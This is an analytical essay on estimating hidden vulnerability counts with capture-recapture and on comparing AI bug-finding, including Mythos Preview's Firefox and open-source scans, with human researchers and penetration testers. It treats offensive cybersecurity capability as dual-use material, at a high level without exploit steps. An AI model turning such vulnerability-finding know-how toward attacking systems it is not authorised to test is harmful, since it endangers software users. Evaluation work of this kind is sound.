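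Repeated searches with language models still have diminishing returns. On average, three of the ten Pillow runs found 76% of everything that all ten found. Switching to a different model can help more than running the same one again. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find vulnerabilities that an AI system from the company AISLE had already found in real projects. Together, the models found most of them, though no single run did. A fixed number of runs found more when spread across different models, because the models missed partly different vulnerabilities.

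### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching another batch. The fewer marked frogs in the second batch, the larger the estimated population. Software engineers have applied this method to code inspections since 1992, when Eick and colleagues treated the defects each inspector found as a separate catch. Geer (2015) proposed using it for vulnerabilities.

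In an invented example, people find 40 bugs in a program and an AI system finds 60, of which 12 are the same. The AI system found 12 of the people's 40 bugs, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the bugs in the program, its 60 bugs imply a total of 200. The usual formula is Chapman's, which corrects for small counts:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

If people found n₁ = 40 bugs, a second search found n₂ = 60, and m = 12 were found by both, the estimated total number of bugs in the program is 41 × 61 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 191. If only 3 were found by both, the estimate is about 624. The estimated thoroughness of the human search therefore falls from 21% of the program's bugs to 6%, although people found 40 in both cases.

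Small overlaps also make the estimate very uncertain. The standard variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 118 to 265 with 12 shared bugs, and about 121 to 1,128 with 3. These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that finding a bug in one search doesn't change how likely it is to be found in the other, which is rarely true of real searches.

The table shows what can go wrong in a program with 200 bugs. In every row, people find 40 and the AI system finds 60.

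| Invented case | Expected shared bugs | Chapman estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 12 | 191 | 200 |
| Both find easy bugs more often | 18 | 131 | 200 |
| The AI system mostly searches code that people neglected | 6 | 356 | 200 |

In the row on easy bugs, 100 of the 200 bugs are easy. People find 36 of the easy bugs and 4 of the hard ones, while the AI system finds 50 of the easy bugs and 10 of the hard ones. Because the two searches overlap heavily on the easy bugs, the formula underestimates the total number of bugs, which makes the prior search look more thorough than it was.

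In the row on neglected code, the program has a popular half and a neglected half with 100 bugs each. People find 36 bugs in the popular half and 4 in the neglected half, while the AI system finds 10 and 50. The two searches find few of the same bugs, so the formula implies far too many unfound bugs. This matters for AI evaluations because developers often choose which code the AI system searches. An evaluator can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each half. On average, the simple version of the formula then gives the right answer of 100 bugs in each half, though the estimate for the neglected half is unreliable because it depends on only 2 shared bugs.

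Both biases can occur together, and one can't tell from the three counts which is larger. An estimate may be close to the truth only because the biases happened to cancel.

False reports inflate the estimated total, because they add to one list and almost never match anything on the other. If only 80% of the AI system's reports are real, the simple formula gives an answer 1.25 times too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) derives this relationship for the case where the other list is complete. Missed matches also inflate the total, because the formula divides by the overlap. Groß gives two figures for the overlap between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, 25% and roughly 60%, and a discrepancy of that size would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.4.

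The AI system also has to search an old version of the code, from before vendors fixed the bugs people reported. It can't rediscover bugs that are no longer there, so an evaluator who compares old human finds with an AI search of the current version will see almost no overlap and conclude that people had barely searched. The system's training data must exclude the later fixes and advisories too. Otherwise it may recall bugs instead of finding them, which would increase the overlap and make the estimated total number of bugs too low.

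### Estimating from two successive searches

When finds are fixed between searches, an evaluator can use the fall in the catch instead of the overlap. This is the Goel-Okumoto calculation again, with two searches of equal effort in place of two years of equal length. If the first search finds n₁ bugs and the second finds n₂, the original total is:

N = n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂)

*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by Aggarwal and Singh of HackerOne, applies this formula, which they take from Geer, to AI. In their hypothetical example, human teams find 80 bugs and then 60, so the estimate is 320. An AI system finds 800 and then 720, so the estimate is 8,000. Aggarwal and Singh conclude that it is probably safe to say vulnerabilities were always dense. The formula can't support that conclusion here because they made up the numbers.

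Real numbers might not settle the question either, because this estimate is as sensitive to small differences as the one based on yearly counts. If the AI system's second search had found 760 bugs instead of 720, the estimate would double to 16,000.

The searches must also be equally good, and AI systems change quickly. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used data transfer tool curl, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that earlier AI tools each led to more bug fixes in curl than Claude Mythos Preview did. He attributes this to the earlier tools having had more and easier bugs to find. Evaluators therefore have to count earlier AI searches as prior search. Otherwise they could attribute a difference in results to the models' skill when it came from the order in which people tried them.

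### Using the method on AI audits

Some researchers now use capture-recapture to judge how complete an AI audit is, as Hirashima's 2026 VSAT study does for web applications. The study treats each of several audit "lenses" as a separate catch, according to Theodoro (2026) in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. If several lenses reveal the same flaws, the audit has probably found most of what lenses of that kind can reveal.

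The estimate would be reliable only if the lenses found flaws independently. Lenses designed to look for different kinds of flaw will have too few findings in common, which pushes the estimate up. If the lenses all use the same model, they may tend to miss the same flaws, and the estimate will then be too low. It also leaves out any flaw that the model never recognises.

Theodoro tested capture-recapture in a setting where the true total was known, using several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. With two logs that tended to lose the same records, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agent had worked on, raised this to 269 of 277. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. By analogy, two runs of one model are a poor pair for capture-recapture,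 and a model paired with a human team or a fuzzer is a better one.

In one of Theodoro's simulations, matching records by their apparent effect instead of an exact identifier reduced the share of intervals containing the true value from about 95% to 40%. In another, the logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that left no trace in the final state, and the share fell to 19%. The intervals were barely wider, so nothing in the output revealed the problem. Theodoro concludes that one has to check the conditions by examining how the records were made. For a bug search, this means documenting who chose the targets, what each searcher already knew and how the evaluator decided that two reports described the same flaw.

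### How often do people find the same bug?

Rediscovery, in which two parties independently find the same vulnerability, is a natural form of recapture. Lbath and colleagues point out that coordinated disclosure depends on rediscovery being rare, since a finder who gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw assumes that nobody else will find it in that time.

The two best-known estimates of how often different parties find the same vulnerability appeared in 2017 and differ by a factor of about three. Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* reports that RAND, a US research organisation, studied some 200 zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor) and found that others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used more than 4,300 vulnerabilities to estimate that at least two parties independently find 15% to 20% of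 vulnerabilities within a year. They have since posted an update, so these may not be their final figures.

| Time allowed | RAND's stockpile | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | – | 13.9% for Android, 12.6% for Chrome |
| 90 days | 0.87% | 20% for Android |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 15% to 20% for all software studied |
| 14 years | 40% | – |

The RAND figures for 90 days and 14 years come from CyberScoop.

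The studies measured different kinds of bug. RAND's bugs came from people who kept them private, and Threatpost's account suggests that such people look for different flaws than public researchers, with different tools. Android and Chrome have bounty programmes that attract many hunters to the same code, so rediscovery should be more common there. Bugs that are easy to find are also more likely to enter a public data set. RAND could not count rediscoveries that the second finder kept secret, so its figure may be too low.

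The RAND figures also show that bugs are not equally easy to find. If others found 5.7% of the remaining bugs every year, they would have found 56% after 14 years, but the actual figure was 40%. Most likely, the easy bugs are found first. However, the choice of time interval also affects the result, as RAND's Lillian Ablon stressed in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

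These rates give a rough status-quo baseline. If an AI system finds 100 bugs, RAND's rate implies that others would have found about 6 of them within a year, for an uplift of about 94. The rate from Herr and colleagues implies 15 to 20, for an uplift of 80 to 85. But both rates come from bugs that people had found. The right rate could be close to zero for neglected code and well above 20% for a bug in a new and popular browser feature.

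### The collisions of 2026

In 2026, Linux maintainers began receiving reports of the same bugs from several finders almost at once. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April, Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows the Linux kernel's security list, said the list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to around ten a week over the past year and five to ten a day since January. Most of the new reports were correct. Duplicates, which Tarreau said had "never happened before", now arrived daily.

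Other maintainers also reported duplicate discoveries. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, saw duplicates within the few days needed to merge a fix. Penligent, a security company, describes a flaw in Linux's code for encrypted network traffic that a second researcher reported nine hours after the first.

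Duplicate reports rise steeply when the total number of reports does, so a rise in duplicates is not enough to show that AI systems all find the same bugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 2,000 equally findable bugs and each stays unrepaired for four weeks after someone reports it. At 2.5 reports a week, about 10 reported bugs are open at any time, so a new report has a 0.5% chance of matching one of them, and a duplicate arrives about once every 80 weeks. At 50 reports a week, about 200 are open, the chance is 10%, and about five duplicates arrive every week. Twenty times as many reports produce 400 times as many duplicates, even though every searcher picks bugs at random.

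Repair time matters just as much. If developers fix each bug in four days instead of four weeks, five duplicates a week would imply only about 290 equally findable bugs. The program could also have thousands of bugs, with searchers concentrating on a few hundred of them. An evaluator can't tell from the number of duplicates whether the program has few bugs or searchers favor the same ones, and would need to compare which bugs each group found and where it had looked.

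Some apparent collisions are not independent discoveries. When somebody publishes a flaw, others search for similar ones. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) describes two serious Linux flaws that became public eight days apart, on 29 April and 7 May. The flaws were different but belonged to the same broad class, so they are evidence that people were searching nearby code, not that two parties had found the same bug. A public code change can also reveal a flaw before its official disclosure, and anyone who works backwards from the fix has not repeated the original search. Leaks through training data are a less likely explanation for duplicates within days. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman argued that embargoes of at most 14 days are far shorter than the time needed to train a new model.

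Collisions between two AI users show how much AI searches overlap, but not whether people without AI would have found the same bugs. HoF-Bench has the same limitation, because cheap models could find most of AISLE's vulnerabilities even if no unaided person ever would have. A human baseline requires cases where an AI system and a person working without AI found the same bug, and these are becoming harder to collect as hunters adopt AI tools. Vendors' private records of duplicate reports from before 2025 may therefore be the best remaining evidence of how much human searches overlapped. An evaluator could run an AI system on the code versions those people searched and compare how often it finds bugs that several people reported with how often it finds bugs that only one person reported.

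## Do AI systems find bugs in code that people had already searched hard?

If AI systems find so many bugs mainly because nobody had looked before, they should find few in software that skilled people have searched for years. Browsers, operating systems and popular open-source libraries therefore offer a test of the neglect explanation, though an imperfect one. A heavily searched program can still contain many easy bugs if it started with enough of them. People also search unevenly, so a famous project may contain files that no expert has read closely.

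### Old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's searches of open-source software. The researchers used much the same file-by-file procedure that Ptacek describes, and Mythos Preview could also run the program to check suspected bugs. To save money, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files.

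The oldest flaw described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. To find it, a reader has to notice that a normally harmless mistake and an overflow in 32-bit arithmetic can together trigger a second mistake, in code that normally can't run.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, someone looking for it should expect to pay about $20,000.

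Even that estimate is very uncertain. One success in 1,000 runs is compatible with a chance of success per run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180 (95% interval), which gives an expected cost per success from about $3,600 to $790,000. The calculation also treats the runs as interchangeable, although they covered different files. The cost of the whole search is more useful for a comparison with human searchers. The search produced several dozen other findings, so if there were 40 in total, each cost up to $500 before anyone checked it.

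FFmpeg is a library that many online services use to process video. Several hundred runs on it cost roughly $10,000 and revealed several vulnerabilities, including one that was 16 years old. A developer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. The flaw appears only if a video frame contains 65,536 slices, whereas real video uses a handful, so a fuzzer is unlikely to trigger it by chance.

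Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg flaw, and they take this as a sign that language models search in a qualitatively different way. Their argument is stronger for fuzzers than for people, because the evidence of human attention concerns whole projects. OpenBSD's long record of reported vulnerabilities shows that people had searched it, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz software like FFmpeg, but we can't infer from either fact how many hours experts spent on the two files in question.

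People who hunt bugs for money also had little reason to look for these flaws. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes the machine, and Carlini and colleagues think that attackers would struggle to exploit the FFmpeg one. The team also chose these examples from thousands of candidates because they were especially interesting. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* calls it more surprising that human researchers had missed such flaws than that the model found them.

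### Firefox

Firefox is a stronger test because there is better evidence that skilled people had searched it. Mozilla has paid outside bug hunters for well over a decade, and its own security team searches Firefox for bugs every day with fuzzers and manual inspection.

The AI search of Firefox began in early 2026 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The search covered almost 6,000 files, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says it found a heap of Firefox security flaws*.

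Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in those two weeks, and Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Carlini and colleagues say all 112 reports were correct. The model's precision was therefore 100% for bugs of any kind and about 20% for vulnerabilities.

Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified, according to the announcement reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down this total, though it splits the last 111 only into rough thirds.

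| How searchers found the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026 | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026. At the 2025 rate of about 25 a month, it would have fixed 75 from February to April 2026. It fixed roughly 550, about 475 more. Some of that increase reflects extra human work, since more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

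An evaluator who counted CVE records would have missed most of these bugs, because Mozilla groups internally found bugs into shared records. Three records for Firefox 150 cover 316 of them.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, which suggests that most weren't trivial. Ben Asher and colleagues' comparison implies that Mozilla fixed a little over 70 high-severity flaws in 2025, so the 180 in this one release are about two and a half times as many, if both figures count individual bugs. But Mozilla assigns high ratings based on the type of memory error, usually without testing for a working attack. Most attacks on Firefox need several flaws together, so an attacker may not be able to use a high-rated bug alone.

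### How well had people searched those parts of Firefox?

Mozilla published details of a dozen bugs from this work, chosen somewhat arbitrarily. One was in code that Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively. Another had been in the browser for 20 years. Several were sandbox escapes. An attacker who already controls the restricted process that displays a web page can use a sandbox escape to break into the rest of the browser. Fuzzers rarely find these bugs, so years of fuzzing are poor evidence that anyone had searched for them well.

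Mozilla's staff directed the model to particular files and functions, using their own judgement and automated signals. The model received files "that have been shown to contain issues", according to TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*. If so, people had already searched those files with some success, which suggests the files weren't neglected. But a file with known bugs is also a promising place to find more, so the people who chose the targets deserve some of the credit for the 271 bugs.

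Earlier human searches had also led Mozilla to block some attacks. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with objects that other code relies on, so Mozilla locked those objects by default. In Mozilla's logs, the model often tried the same approach and failed.

### Mozilla's comparison with its best researchers

In a statement that LWN reproduces, Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla said it had found no type or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. It also hadn't seen any bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

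On the effort curve, this describes a searcher with a higher b and roughly the same N. Mozilla's opinion carries weight because its staff have examined many reports from leading researchers. But nobody timed an expert searching the same files. The staff judged finished reports, and a bug often looks easier to find after someone has explained it.

Later releases show that the model didn't find everything. Mozilla (2026) credits named outsiders with finding several high-impact flaws, including sandbox escapes, that it fixed in Firefox 153 in July. Those outsiders may have used AI, and some of the flaws may be in newer code. Mozilla had already said in May that its searches had not found all the hidden bugs.

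### Comparing models on the same code

Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities, about 12 times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found, but we can't attribute the difference to the model alone. Mozilla credits both better models and much better techniques for directing them, and it built its own search system between the two counts. A reader on LWN objected that the models should have searched the same code under the same conditions. But searching second put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus 4.6 found.

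Carlini and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

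Neglect can't explain this difference, because both models searched the same code. But giving each model the same number of runs doesn't give them the same budget. Fort's *System Over Model* assumes that Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If so, the money spent on Mythos Preview might have bought five Opus 4.6 runs at each entry point, which could have closed part of the gap in crashes.

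### A scan of more than 1,000 projects

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which underpin much of the internet and of the company's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Important software can still be neglected, so the projects' importance doesn't show that people had already searched them hard for bugs.

By 22 May 2026 the scan had produced 23,019 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it.

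The scan covered more than 1,000 projects, of which 281 had received reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes Anthropic's own description of the 281 as projects that had received reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* instead gives 281 as the number of projects scanned.

The table sets the May figures beside the latest ones from Anthropic (2026).

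| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The columns are not directly comparable. The November figures cover all Claude models, and Anthropic had removed many duplicates by then, which made some totals lower than in October. The reports are also not a subset of the valid findings, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

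The high share of valid findings probably doesn't apply to the whole list, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious candidates. In May, the model had rated 27% of all candidates high or critical, but these made up about 90% of those reviewed. Echo, a software supply chain company, also thinks the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security. The count of "valid" findings also overstates the number of new and useful finds, because it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

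Anthropic estimated in May that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It had found that 62.4% of the reviewed candidates rated high or critical deserved such a rating, and it applied that share to all 6,202 candidates with those ratings. The estimate is reasonable only if the unreviewed candidates are as likely to deserve their ratings as the reviewed ones.

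Severity ratings also depended on who gave them. In an early batch of 198 reports, contractors working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating 89% of the time. Among 27 flaws with CVE records, the independent or maintainers' rating matched the model's in 13 cases and was lower in 13 of the other 14. Only one of the eight flaws the model rated critical kept that rating. Maintainers rated one of them low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

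The number of fixes is the safest count of vulnerabilities, but it is too low because maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported findings by November. Several had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to slow down. The true number is therefore probably well above 629, but the scan can't show how far above.

Anthropic's list of about 95 CVE records from the programme also can't show whether neglected projects yielded more bugs. Of these records, 37 concern just three projects: the cryptography library wolfSSL, the remote desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. The Linux kernel has two, and the widely used OpenSSL, nginx and PostgreSQL have one each. This pattern could arise because people had searched some projects less than others, but also because the AI searched some projects more or because some maintainers publish faster. An evaluator would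 need to know how many runs each project received and how much code it contains.

### What happens when someone points to the right function?

AISLE sells a competing system for finding bugs. In April 2026 its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. These were the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing code, which copies data from the network into a space that may be too small for it.

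In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the vulnerable function from each system, often with hints. The hints for OpenBSD included advice to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, a second came close, and another described the code as robust.

Kurt Boberg of Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five other models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that each model had eight attempts at each task and was simply asked to find the vulnerability.

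| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2 of 40 attempts named it first, with a partial explanation | 1 of 40 attempts named it first, with a partial explanation |
| Vulnerable function only | All 24 attempts by the three leading models identified its nature | 3 of 40 attempts explained it fully and called the code unsafe |

When Semgrep gave the leading models only the function to read, they recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, much as Fort's models had. This is more favourable to the models than Semgrep's summary suggests, which says that no model found either flaw "without extremely revealing hints".

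Giving a model the vulnerable function removes most of the search because it removes nearly all the chances to be wrong. In a hypothetical program with 100,000 functions, 10 are vulnerable, and a model flags all 10 along with 5% of the safe ones. The model scores 100% when tested only on vulnerable functions, but on the whole program it produces about 5,010 reports, including about 5,000 false alarms that someone has to check.

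The models in Fort's test raised false alarms much more often on one especially hard case, the FreeBSD function after developers had fixed its vulnerability. A critic had pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability there. Fort then tested the fixed function repeatedly, and the models wrongly called it vulnerable in 13 of 19 runs. Ordinary safe code should cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but in a large program even a much lower rate would produce far more false alarms than real bugs.

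### The replies from AISLE and Semgrep

Fort acknowledges that the first test gives an upper bound on how well the models would do without help. But any good search system divides a program into small pieces before a model examines them, so Fort considers the test a fair measure of how well models examine those pieces. To test the whole process, Fort built a simple scanner in which a cheap model writes notes on each file, uses the notes to look for bugs, then checks its own findings in several rounds.

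Five of six cheap or mid-priced models found the known flaw in at least two of three runs when given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Only 1 of 18 runs on the fixed version raised a false alarm. Fort then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with one of the cheapest models. The scan produced hundreds of findings, and Fort examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with AI coding assistants. Some were real, unfixed bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still uncertain. The scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees.

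This answers much, but not all, of the objection about hand-picked functions. Flagging the right file helps only if someone then looks at that finding, and Fort doesn't show that the known FreeBSD flaw would have ranked in the top 40. Fort also designed the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, and tuned it for memory errors of that kind. The scanner produced candidates in OpenBSD, but Fort doesn't claim it found the 27-year-old flaw.

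Such results can change between runs. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but clearbluejar revised that conclusion after running the scan again.

Semgrep replies that finding a known bug means little without the false-alarm rate and some evidence that the method works elsewhere. Semgrep's *Mythos* compares such tests to vendors' rush to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw, after it was already public. It also says that Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in building working attacks, not finding vulnerabilities.

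The failures in Semgrep's tests are not conclusive either. A model that fails eight times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 31% (95% confidence), and Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD a thousand times. The setup also affects the results. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 did reproduce the OpenBSD flaw, for less than $30 per file, while GPT-5.4 did not. Both models only partly reproduced the FFmpeg flaw. None of these tests gave Mythos Preview the same trial as the other models, so they can't show how much better it is.

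The two operating-system flaws seem to have survived for different reasons. Small models can recognise the FreeBSD flaw in a single file, so an expert who read that file carefully would probably have noticed it too. The flaw survived for 17 years, which suggests that few experts read the file that carefully, even though FreeBSD is well known. Most models missed the OpenBSD flaw even when they were given the exact function, so more human attention might not have been enough to find it.

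### Other searches after Mythos Preview

In contrast to its result on Firefox, Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, Daniel Stenberg's data transfer tool, which people and earlier AI tools had already searched heavily. But more bugs remained. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that curl's developers had disclosed 18 more vulnerabilities by the end of June, six of them found by AISLE. Fort says Mythos Preview had missed the oldest flaw ever found in curl.

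AISLE also reports that its system found several critical flaws in FreeBSD, including one about two decades old, after Anthropic had searched the code. AISLE is a competitor with an interest in showing such results, but they are still evidence that even a strong AI search leaves bugs behind, so a short list of finds doesn't prove that a program is nearly free of bugs. The results also fit the view that experts had left many bugs in famous software and that more than one AI system can find them.

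Results on heavily searched software may also overstate how well AI systems find bugs in neglected software. Language models work best on code that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. A model may therefore be better at finding bugs in Firefox than in obscure printer software.

### What would people have found for the same money?

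The Firefox result rules out the simplest version of the neglect explanation, that AI systems find bugs only where no competent person has looked. It doesn't show that the model would beat skilled people at equal effort, because no human team searched the same files with the same budget.

At its 2025 rate of about 25 fixes a month, Mozilla would have needed about 11 months to fix 271 bugs, or longer if they became harder to find. To estimate the cost of human researchers, an evaluator needs to know how much effort went into those 25 monthly fixes. If it was equivalent to 5 people searching full time, finding 271 bugs would take about 54 researcher-months and cost $0.5 million to $2.2 million, at the earlier invented rates of $10,000 to $40,000 per researcher-month. If it was equivalent to 20 people, the search would take about 217 researcher-months and cost $2.2 million to $8.7 million.

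Both staffing figures are invented, and Mozilla gives no cost for the AI search. If the search cost $100,000 including staff time, the model would have been far cheaper than people under either staffing assumption. If it cost $3 million, whether the model was cheaper would depend on how many people had been searching before and what they were paid.

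## What do comparisons on the same targets and budgets show?

Researchers rarely have people and AI systems search the same targets with the same budget. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that only 12% of the papers it covers compare an AI agent with people.

Two useful trials concern penetration testing, in which testers attack a running network with the owner's permission and report its weaknesses. These include default passwords and outdated programs as well as previously unknown bugs, so the trials are only indirect evidence about searching source code for bugs.

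### Ten professionals and an AI agent

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each person a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which one language model assigns tasks to others, and scored its first ten hours of work.

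Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to detect and exploit. Testers earned less if they confirmed a weakness without exploiting it.

| Searcher | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 9 | 95.2 |
| Median of the ten people | 6.5 | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 53.2 |

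The stronger version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten people. It came third by number of valid findings, so the result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for meaningful statistical tests. The highest-scoring person had explored the network's public side before the official start, so that person worked longer than the recorded hours. The published instructions to participants don't mention AI tools, so some of the ten may have used them.

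The human testers had a fairly realistic task but weaker incentives than usual. They were paid a flat fee, which resembles the fixed price of a commercial test, but they had no client to keep and earned nothing extra for additional findings. They also had at most four days of access, whereas most commercial tests last one to two weeks.

The comparison matched hours rather than spending. The stronger version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour in model fees, so one person's $2,000 would have paid for about 34 hours of it. Lin and colleagues highlight a lower figure of $18 an hour, but that is for the GPT-5 version, which had 5 of its 11 reports rejected. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agent at all times.

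One person's findings are also a poor guide to what people in general would find. Together the ten professionals made 49 different valid findings, most of which came from only one or two people each. Eight of the ten found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that all ten people missed because modern browsers refused to open its login page.

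Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed. With the hints, it found each at least once, which suggests it had trouble detecting them rather than exploiting them. The models in this study are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

### Forty testers, half of them with AI

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, with 40 people. The researchers paired participants mainly by experience and randomly chose one person in each pair to work with Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other person could not use any language model. Everyone spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a purpose-built network and received about $150. The researchers also ran the same AI system once without a person.

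| Result | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Mean score | 66.0 | 26.8 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Made findings in the inner network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The person with AI made more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. Model fees were about 5% of participants' pay, so the two groups had nearly the same budget in hours and money. Earlier neglect of some targets can't explain the gap, because everyone started with a fresh copy of the same network. The extra 9.7 findings per person are therefore a gain at equal effort, which most evidence about AI bug finding doesn't measure.

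The size of the gain depends on who took part. Half of the people without AI made two findings or fewer, and the pay was under $20 an hour with no bonus for results. An assistant that does much of the work may help such people more than it would help a motivated expert. Someone working without AI got the highest score. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a cheap model, and a stronger one might have widened the gap.

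The advantage also shrinks when each group's findings are pooled. People with AI made 2.7 times as many findings each, but as a group they made only 1.7 times as many distinct findings (104 against 62). One reason is that the AI users tended to follow the same route. Of the 13 who made findings in the inner network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that no AI user managed to exploit. The group without AI made 16 findings that the AI group missed, including 11 of high or critical severity.

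Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can go deeper into a network than either alone. The evidence that they go deeper than AI alone is weak, because AI was run alone only once. Seven of the 20 people with AI also found nothing in the inner network, so a single run of AI alone would have a 35% chance of finding nothing there even if AI did just as well without a person.

### Why a leaderboard doesn't compare skill

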